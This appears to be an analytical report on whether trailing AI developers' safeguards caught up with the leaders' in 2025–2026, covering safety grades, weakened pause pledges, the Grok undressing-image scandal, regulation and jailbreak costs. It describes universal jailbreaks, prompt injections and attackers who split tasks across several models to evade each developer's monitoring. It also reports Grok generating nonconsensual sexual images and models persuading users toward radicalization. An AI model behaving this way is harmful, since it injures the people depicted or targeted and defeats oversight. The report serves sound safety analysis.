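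| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
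| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Small changes in a score mean little, partly because the assessment itself changed between editions. The institute raised the number of indicators from 33 to 35 and then 37, replaced some reviewers, and dropped two attack tests, by Gray Swan and Cisco, that had been on the July 2025 list. The grading scale stayed the same, with an A+ worth 4.3 points and an F worth 0. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C in July 2026 was a drop of 0.03 points, which took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

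The three leaders gained most of their points by December 2025, and their scores have stayed level since. Anthropic's lead over xAI was about 1.4 points in the first two editions and 1.5 in the third, then rose to 2.0. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. Meta's change in rank exaggerates its improvement, because only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth. xAI's fall reflects a real decline, since its grade dropped in four of the six areas and was already an F in the other two.

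xAI's HarmBench score more than doubled between the evidence for the third edition and the evidence for the fourth, while its grade fell from D to F. These facts are compatible because the grades mostly measure what a company discloses and promises. Only four of the 37 indicators are test results, and they all sit in one area, "current harms", which has nine. If the reviewers weighted indicators equally, which they don't have to do, tests would make up

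4/9 × 1/6 ≈ 7%

of a company's score. The other 93% covers matters such as whistleblowing policies, published safety plans, lobbying and answers to the institute's own survey. xAI did not return the survey in 2026, and reviewers criticized it for "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and for reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

Other companies show the same mismatch. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max had the best HELM Safety average in the 2026 index, 0.98, but the company got a D-. Meta moved up even though the institute had no HELM scores for its new model, Muse Spark, and the company's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and answered the survey. In July 2025 the institute advised DeepSeek to "address extreme jailbreak vulnerability before next release". DeepSeek's next release, V3.1, was as easy to jailbreak as the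 last, yet the company's grade rose from F to D that December, when the institute credited its employees with speaking more openly about severe risks.

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, came last and objected that the index penalizes openness. It argued that businesses using its models can add whatever controls they need, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That is fair for businesses, but it doesn't address the worry that people will download the weights to misuse them. Mistral also did poorly on tests unrelated to disclosure. Its model scored 0.47 on HarmBench, the same as R1 half a year earlier. Axios also points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

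The grades help readers judge whether a company has the habits that tend to produce good safeguards, but they are poor evidence of whether the safety gap has narrowed.

### Weaker pledges

The leaders can also move toward the trailing developers by lowering their standards. A company's safety framework lists the abilities it considers dangerous and the measures it will take when a model approaches them. In the clearest case in 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous.

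Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals' behavior. Google DeepMind in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

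The evidence that the leaders lowered their standards is in the text of their frameworks and the reviewers' comments, and the grades barely reflect it. In the same edition, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- because the panel judged its framework the most detailed of all. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

Removing a pledge to pause, unlike removing a filter or refusal training, does not make any existing model easier to jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest measured defenses in July 2026, when the institute criticized their pledges. The pledges matter for models that companies have not built yet. If a company cannot make its safeguards strong enough for a very dangerous model, a firm pledge would require it to stop, while a conditional one would let it go ahead if a rival already has.

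Under conditional pledges, a trailing developer that releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards may also give the leaders grounds to relax their own requirements. The leaders argue that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals and protects nobody from their models. The panel answered that if every developer reasons this way, they all fall to the standard of the least careful. Both arguments depend on how much a leader's pause would slow the others down, which the index does not measure.

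In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these statements apply only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. None of the companies offered to stop first or specified what would trigger or end a pause.

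## Whether criticism or regulation caused the changes

Criticism and regulators got xAI to publish more about its models and to restrict Grok's image tools. There is little evidence that either made any trailing developer's models harder to jailbreak. The largest measured gain was on plain requests, and it came at companies under very different amounts of pressure, so much of it probably has another cause.

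### How to judge a cause

Judging whether pressure changed a developer's behavior requires dating the pressure, then finding the next change the developer could have made in response. A company can alter a filter within days, but retraining takes longer, so a model released two weeks after a scandal is poor evidence either way. A change made before the pressure began can't be a reaction to it, though companies sometimes act ahead of a law whose starting date they know.

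The next step is a comparison, because a company may improve after criticism simply because the whole industry is improving. A rough estimate is

effect of pressure ≈ change at the pressured developer − change at similar developers under less pressure

xAI's score on HELM's version of HarmBench rose by 51 points between November 2025 and May 2026. Google's rose by 22 and DeepSeek's by 21. Subtracting either from xAI's gain leaves about 30 points that a general trend doesn't explain. OpenAI and Anthropic would be bad comparisons because their scores started near the top of the scale and could hardly rise.

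The cause of that 30-point change is still unclear, because during those months xAI faced a new California law and a scandal over images, and replaced its model several times. It helps to check whether the improvement came in the area people had complained about, and what kind of improvement it was. A company can publish a model card without changing the model, and its own test results may reflect its choice of test, so only outside tests are good evidence that a model has become harder to misuse.

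### DeepSeek after the criticism of R1

R1 drew bad press within two weeks of its release in January 2025. Several governments also barred DeepSeek's app from official devices, mostly because of how it handled data. DeepSeek had plenty of time to respond before its later releases. R1-0528 came out four months after R1, V3.1 seven months after R1, and the V4-Pro preview fifteen months after R1.

None of these later DeepSeek models resisted jailbreaks measurably better than R1 when tested without a filter, although the Future of Life Institute had urged DeepSeek in July 2025 to fix the problem. V3.1 came out too soon afterward for that advice to have had much effect, but V4-Pro came out late enough for DeepSeek to have acted on it.

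DeepSeek disclosed more about safety for a while. It published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, though the journal's reviewers may have influenced that more than the press did. But the V4 technical report has no section on safety. DeepSeek added an optional risk filter to its API in November 2026, 22 months after R1, which is too late to credit to the original criticism.

DeepSeek's 21-point gain on HarmBench for plain requests was about the same as Google's, so there is no extra improvement to attribute to criticism. Z.ai received far less hostile coverage, yet it released a model that withstood attacks better than DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek gives its models away and depends little on American customers, so bad publicity in the United States probably did it little harm.

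### The card for Grok 4

xAI seems to have responded to criticism faster, at least on disclosure. Researchers at rival companies criticized it in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, and xAI published the card on 20 August, six weeks after the model.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models also began to apply that month, on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. But models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply, so the law did not oblige xAI to publish anything about Grok 4 that summer. Google and OpenAI had also published some model cards late, which suggests that xAI might have published one eventually without prompting. However, xAI had never published a card for any earlier Grok. The criticism probably led xAI to publish the card sooner, and may be why it published one at all.

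xAI continued to publish model cards for most of its later models, and it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in late 2025. According to the institute, xAI reported that it had commissioned outside safety tests and had given testers more than five weeks with a version of the model that had no refusal training or filters. xAI did not name the testers.

Grok's resistance to misuse remained weak after the criticism. Grok 4 may have become stricter between July and August 2025 because xAI added a standing instruction, but it was still the weakest of six models on HarmBench that November. A year after the criticism, FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 with a random search. The critics had complained mainly about a missing document, so xAI could satisfy them by writing it, without making Grok harder to misuse.

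### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, X, the social network that shares an owner with xAI, added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Many people used it to digitally undress real women and children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

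Most of the dates below come from that judgment and from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canadian privacy law.

| Date | Pressure | What X or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | | Launched the editing button |
| 28 December | Public complaints | Began searching for and removing images |
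| 4 January 2026 | | Strengthened filters against sexualized images of children |
| 5 January | Britain's regulator contacted X | |
| 8 January | | Blocked Grok's public account on X from undressing real people and limited its image tool to paying users |
| 12 January | Britain opened an investigation | |
| 14 January | | Extended the block to Grok's app, website and private chats on X |
| 15–16 January | Canada opened an investigation; California ordered xAI to stop | |
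| 20 January | | Added further technical limits worldwide |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation | |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court banned the practice | |

The first limits came before any regulator in the table had opened a formal case, so they must have been a response to publicity or to fear of regulators. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, three days before the block on Grok's public account (Ofcom, 2026). The timing is equally consistent with a response to Ofcom and a response to two weeks of bad headlines.

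X's choice of where to apply the limits is better evidence that it was responding at least partly to the law. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that X's January changes included further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal". Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok, and lifted their blocks after X announced the changes.

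The changes had a visible effect on X itself. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, found that the share of sampled Grok images showing people in minimal clothing fell from over half around New Year to close to 10% by 13–14 January. X also told the Canadian commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but the commissioner objected that the starting figure was unknown.

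Grok remained easy to misuse in private. Nine Reuters reporters gave it clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, after the 20 January limits. The 15-point drop has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

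The reporters also tried identical or nearly identical requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined all of them. Most studies of the scandal lack such a comparison group. After weeks of worldwide pressure on Grok, a gap of 67 points remained between it and these rivals, which had faced no such pressure. Their developers had solved the problem before the scandal, so the technology for refusing such requests already existed.

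On 6 March 2026, lawyers for X and xAI wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed such images of real people. Three days later Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, used Grok to make a video undressing a real man. The Amsterdam District Court found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked, and saw a contradiction between their claim that Grok could no longer produce sexual images of children and their argument that nobody could guarantee full compliance. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) adds that xAI had asked not to be penalized for what malicious users did.

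The court banned xAI from generating such images of Dutch residents without their consent, and banned X from offering Grok while it could still be used this way. Breaking the order carries a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Canada's privacy commissioner cannot fine companies. In June 2026 he found that X and xAI had broken privacy law and asked them to suspend the image tool until they could prove their safeguards worked, but they refused. "I can't force them to do it," he said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). They did agree to annual independent audits, with statistics on how well the safeguards work, and to regular searches for images that get past the safeguards. If they do this, outsiders will get evidence that no other regulator has obtained so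 far.

A day later, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available through Grok. This shows that existing images were poorly removed, but it is weaker evidence that Grok was still making new ones.

The regulators with the largest possible fines have been the slowest to act. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it had made no findings by 14 October, when it narrowed the case to illegal content. It also decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the case concerns the social network rather than the developer of the model. The European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it (Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*). That case was still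 undecided in early December. In Britain, Jess Asato, a member of parliament who had campaigned against AI porn, sued xAI in October to have pictures of her deleted and to stop Grok from making more (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026).

Ofcom got one quick result. It found that X's age checks sometimes let unverified accounts see pornography, and X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). This is the clearest case of a regulator causing a change. Ofcom had found a specific defect that X could repair without giving up a product, though the defect had little to do with Grok.

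The scandal does not seem to have made Grok harder to misuse in other ways. Grok 4.20, released that March, did worse than its predecessor on xAI's own test of malicious agent tasks. Grok did improve in biology, but there had been no comparable outcry about biology.

The scandal also happened despite rules that already required companies to assess risks. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". xAI's own privacy assessment had reached a similar conclusion about sexualized deepfakes.

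### What the laws require

Laws on AI models vary a good deal in whether they require safeguards that work or only documents about safeguards.

| Rule | Who it covers | Since | What it requires of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Models offered in the EU; the safety duties cover only those with "systemic risk" | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test the model with attacks and reduce serious risks |
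| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it | August 2025 | Safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks; outside testing |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | Follow the company's own published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | January 2027 | Much as in California |
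| China's interim measures for generative AI, with a technical standard | Services offered to the public in mainland China | August 2023; standard from 2024 | Refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and at most 5% of acceptable ones |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Outside estimates suggest that training the base model behind DeepSeek's R1 took a few times 10^24, so R1 falls below both the European and the Californian thresholds. A law that uses training compute to decide which models to regulate can miss a capable model trained with relatively little compute.

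The AI Act's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

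The safety chapter covers safeguards and testing as well as paperwork. Signatories promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and retraining, taking into account how they distribute the model. They must also bring in qualified outside testers, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find qualified testers. Testers should get access to versions with few safeguards. However, the code sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so each company decides its own.

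In late 2025 the companies that had signed the code looked better on outside testing. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI named their outside testers, while Google and xAI reported using outside testers but didn't name them. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, none of which had signed. But the Google and xAI models it examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out before the code took effect. The companies most willing to sign were probably those that already followed most of the code.

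SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The revenue threshold for large developers counts affiliated companies, so xAI exceeds it through SpaceX regardless of what Grok earns. A company that makes false statements about its framework or fails to follow it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no standard for how well a model must resist misuse.

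xAI's cards did not become more punctual in 2026, so there is no sign that this law sped up its disclosure. xAI published its cards with its models in the autumn of 2025, but in 2026 those for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 were late, although Grok 4.6's was on time. The late cards don't prove a violation, because the law covers only models above its compute threshold.

A law that enforces a company's own promises may also give it a reason to promise less. The leading developers weakened their pledges to pause during the period when these laws arrived. They mostly blamed their competitors, and nobody has shown that the laws contributed. The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Regulation is therefore more likely to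 have lengthened the documents than to have strengthened the safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it cannot have caused much of the change seen by December 2026. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments replaced that ban with rules close to California's and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

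Of the rules in the table, only China's set a pass mark for refusals, and they also limit over-refusal. The standard's list of forbidden content covers political subjects, discrimination and infringements of personal rights, and companies test with ordinary questions rather than jailbreaks. The rules apply to services for the public in China, so they require little of a developer that only publishes downloadable weights. DeepSeek's safeguards closely match this division. Its own service has a filter that refers to local law, while almost any jailbreak works on its downloadable model. The optional API filter follows the same division, since it is meant for businesses that serve the public. Chinese regulation may well explain why DeepSeek's filter exists, but the rules predate R1, so they don't explain any later improvement.

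The most direct response to the Grok scandal is the EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people, which took effect in early December 2026. Unlike the rules above, it forbids a specific kind of harm. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions help much while the EU has yet to enforce its existing ones, and the undecided case against X supports that doubt. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had weeks left to add measures against illegal intimate images.

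### Mistral and the unanswered survey

If regulation narrows the safety gap, European developers ought to do well, but Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking. The institute calls this result a "European dissonance".

This is weaker evidence against regulation than it looks. The AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based, so OpenAI and xAI have the same duties there as Mistral. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute had also never graded Mistral before, so the index cannot show whether the company's safeguards had improved since the Act began to apply.

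Mistral's result does rule out the stronger claim that signing the code is enough. The company signed all three chapters in 2025, yet by mid-2026 it had not published a safety framework that satisfied the institute, and its model scored 0.47 on HarmBench. Either the model fell below the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter required little of the company, or the chapter applied but had not yet changed much.

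Responses to the institute's survey provide another test. The institute asks companies about matters they don't publish, such as whistleblower protections and outside testing. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which are based in the United States, China and France, did not answer in 2026. Nearly all companies within each jurisdiction face the same rules, but Z.ai, under the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek, did answer. Meta also answered, though it had refused to sign the European code.

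xAI's silence is the most informative because it had answered the previous survey. Then Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed the participation of five leading companies as "a win for transparency". By the next survey SB 53 was in force and xAI had become less open with the institute. Lawsuits and investigations over Grok's images may have made its lawyers cautious, in which case legal pressure would have reduced voluntary disclosure. That is a guess, since xAI has not explained it.

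No law requires a company to answer a nonprofit's questions, and not answering doesn't prove that its safeguards are weak. Alibaba also ignored the survey, but its Qwen3.6-Max had the best average on HELM's safety tests. A company's failure to answer is better evidence of its attitude to outside scrutiny than of how easily people can misuse its models.

### Other explanations

Pressure from customers, rather than from critics or regulators, could also explain the changes. A bank that builds a service on Grok does not want it to write threats or explain how to make explosives, but it also doesn't want harmless questions refused. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Grok's refusals on HELM changed as such a customer would want, rising sharply for harmful requests and hardly at all for harmless ones. SpaceXAI's emphasis on not blocking useful biology also fits this explanation.

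However, businesses that use agents should worry most about prompt injections, and Grok 4.20 did much worse against those than earlier models. Government customers can also want fewer refusals. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI and Mistral sought defense partnerships and that the leading developers dropped earlier bans on military use. Military buyers may ask for fewer refusals in some of the areas where safety testers want more.

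Trailing developers can also copy methods that their rivals have published, such as OpenAI's safety training and Anthropic's filters. If copying explained the improvement, their models should resist jailbreaks better, since these methods are designed for that. Copying might explain Grok's gains in biology, where xAI added what it called a more robust filter in November 2025. But LatchBio found that the model itself, rather than a filter, made nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals, so if xAI copied anything, it was probably a training method. DeepSeek had access to the same publications but made no measurable progress against jailbreaks.

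More capable models may follow a refusal policy better because they are better at recognizing what a request is for and at applying a written rule to cases their training did not cover. This would raise scores on plain requests at many companies at about the same time, regardless of press criticism or regulation, but would do little against attackers who adapt. The evidence fits both predictions. Google and DeepSeek gained almost the same amount on HarmBench, and UK AISI found that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

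Ability alone doesn't explain the roughly 30 extra points that xAI gained, or Mistral's low score. Greater ability can also work against safety, as Grok 4.20's greater willingness to obey harmful standing instructions suggests. A model that is better at following its developer's policy may also be better at following an abuser's, unless the developer teaches it whose instructions to follow.

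## What the record predicts for future models

Outside pressure has so far done little to make trailing developers' models harder to jailbreak. If that continues, models that companies host themselves will probably improve one field at a time, while downloadable models stay easy to misuse. The resulting harm will depend on whether attackers switch to poorly protected models, and on how soon those models become as capable as the well-protected ones.

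### The weakest-model argument

A person whom one model refuses can try another. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers could "shop around", and FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole field depends greatly on the weakest models within reach. For any given task,

cost of misuse = lowest cost of breaking any model that can do the task

The first row of the table gives FAR.AI's average cost of finding a universal jailbreak in July 2026. The other rows are hypothetical, and assume that finding one for the models of a company that catches up with the leaders would also cost more than $14,000.

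| Situation | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | $58 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI become ten times harder to break | $58 | $278 | over $140,000 | $58 |
| Only Google catches up | $58 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | $58 |
| Only xAI catches up | over $14,000 | $278 | over $14,000 | $278 |
| xAI and Google both catch up | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

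Strengthening the weakest model raises the lowest cost of a jailbreak only to that of the next weakest model, and strengthening any other model doesn't raise it at all. If only xAI caught up with the other developers, an attacker would pay $220 more. Under FAR.AI's second, field-by-field estimate, the lowest cost would rise two- to threefold in the four fields where Grok was jailbroken. It would not change in biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

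The table leaves out open-weight models, which FAR.AI kept off its first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. But its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the team tests every major open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a podcast interview. A determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The last row of the table is therefore too optimistic for any task that a good open-weight model can do. If xAI and Google caught up, misuse would become harder only for tasks that open-weight models can't do.

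### How attackers behave

The calculation doesn't include account bans by developers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It recorded 13,873 actions by them, or about 17 each, so the average account was used a good deal before it was banned. Bans are also easy to evade. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that everyone he knows in China has a Claude account, although Anthropic has moved to block customers there. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would add a cost to each new account without identifying the customer.

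A ban at one company doesn't carry over to another. OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that an actor it had already disrupted was the same one Anthropic had just flagged, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Monitoring accounts raises the cost of misusing the best-protected models, but it doesn't prevent misuse of downloaded weights. FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out this added cost, and counting it would widen the gap between strongly and weakly protected models.

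It is harder to establish whether attackers switch to another model when one refuses. The clearest case comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *DeepSeek Ran Autonomous Cyberattacks That Claude and OpenAI Safety Controls Blocked* reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker tried to use Claude and OpenAI's models for an automated campaign, and both refused. The hacker ran it on DeepSeek, which did not refuse.

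Other attackers combine several models. Axios reports that the groups OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan. Deepwatch, a security firm, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for the reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out the commands. Combining models is worse for safeguards than switching from one to another, because each developer sees only part of the work, which may look harmless.

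Many attackers keep using the leading developers' models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes prompts that Cisco's Talos team collected from attackers' machines, which ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted over eight months, in areas from fraud to conventional weapons, and all but one used models below its most capable class. Some misuse doesn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Russia that used ChatGPT to translate posts and write short comments, requests that a model has little reason to refuse.

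Both kinds of evidence are skewed. A company sees only the misuse of its own products, so it misses attackers who leave for a downloaded model, and Unit 42's case became news because it was striking. The share of refused attackers who switch is therefore unknown, but it determines how much one company's safeguards reduce misuse overall. If they stop 100 attackers and 40 of those move to a weaker model that serves them just as well, the safeguards have still prevented 60 cases. The weakest-model argument holds for the other 40, who are probably the more determined ones.

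The last objection is that weaker models may not be capable enough to help. A jailbroken model can do worse at a task than one that answers without a jailbreak. Cognitive Revolution mentions an ETH Zurich study in which jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but also newer work from Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent models. The V4-Pro model that FAR.AI jailbroke also kept nearly all of its ability.

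The best open-weight models can also do serious hacking. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the harm had nonetheless been much smaller than predicted. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, yet little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it". Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and a rise in reported flaws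 can also mean that defenders are finding them sooner. So the objection fails for finding and exploiting flaws, but it may hold for whole attacks on well-defended targets. The objection also weakens with every release, so timing matters.

### Two delays

Suppose that a leading developer releases a model with a new ability and strong safeguards. If C is a trailing developer's capability lag and S is its safeguard lag, the public can get the ability without the protection for

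exposed period = S − C

months, or not at all if S is smaller than C.

The best estimate of C for hacking comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. UK AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

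FAR.AI puts the work behind the best safeguards at more than a year. If S is 12 months, the exposed period is

12 − 7 = 5 months to 12 − 4 = 8 months

With the 2025 lag, the same calculation gives an exposed period of 2 to 6 months. The period has grown because the ability spread faster, even though nobody's safeguards got worse. A trailing developer that catches up in ability but not in safeguards makes the situation more dangerous.

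This is an illustration, and both numbers are uncertain. Estimates of C depend on the subject and the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on hacking scores, while Epoch AI's index of general ability gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in general ability as of 3 December. *How far behind are open models?*, an older analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on tests whose questions are private.

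| Source | Ability | C, in months | Exposed period if S = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, models of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 | 2–6 |
| UK AISI, models of 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 | 5–6 |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 | 8 |
| Raschka | General | 3 | 9 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4–6 | 6–8 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8–10 | 2–4 |

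Private tests are probably the better guide, because Clark suspects, in the newsletter *Import AI 465*, that Moonshot tuned K3 to public ones. Even so, the exposed period is at least two months in every row.

S is less certain than C. The year that FAR.AI cites is how long the pioneers took, and a follower that copies published designs could be quicker. A follower could also start late, which would add to S. By the rough estimate from Grok's record, xAI took about 14 months in biology. A developer that already has good filters can put them on its next model at once, so S for a new ability in the same field could fall close to zero. The exposed period would then happen only once.

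C can also change suddenly. UK AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, open models took about half a year to repeat it. For a hosted rival close to the leaders in ability, C is near zero, so the exposed period is nearly as long as S. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, so almost any lag in Google's safeguards would add to the exposed period.

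For downloaded models, S has no end, so exposure ends when the people under threat have prepared. UK AISI treats C as the warning time those people have. An organization that needs a year to repair its software, as Gleave says some hospitals do, would be exposed for the same 5 to 8 months, whatever the developers of hosted models do.

### The case for convergence

One reason to expect trailing developers to catch up is that the defenses already exist. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known kind of attack with a known defense. Grok and Gemini resisted attacks in biology but not in chemistry or explosives, so xAI and Google seem able to build strong safeguards but had not yet done so in every domain. Gleave, who doubted for a decade that anyone could solve this problem, now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attack requires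 detailed help over a long conversation, because the model must understand the harmful purpose and keep cooperating without triggering any monitor.

Developers also fix some problems when outsiders report them. FAR.AI found that models would try to persuade simulated users on harmful subjects such as radicalization, and told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer versions tried this much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But knowing about a weakness does not guarantee a fix, as DeepSeek's record shows. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that one developer dismissed a serious universal jailbreak as not on its roadmap, while another gave the same kind of finding top priority.

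Customer demand is a weaker reason to expect safety gaps to narrow, because customers would have to notice poor safeguards and care enough to pay for better ones. In August 2026, F5, which sells security products, ranked GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 models on ability but 24th on resistance to attack. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI estimated a cost of $0.28 per task for V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, so a buyer would have to value safeguards very highly to choose Claude. The best sign of customer demand for safeguards is DeepSeek's optional API filter, which came late.

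Liability has had even less effect on jailbreaks. The court orders against Grok concerned sexualized images, whose victims can recognize themselves and sue. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker, and an attacker who used downloaded weights leaves no record with the developer. The threat of lawsuits will probably narrow the gap first for harms that people can see and trace.

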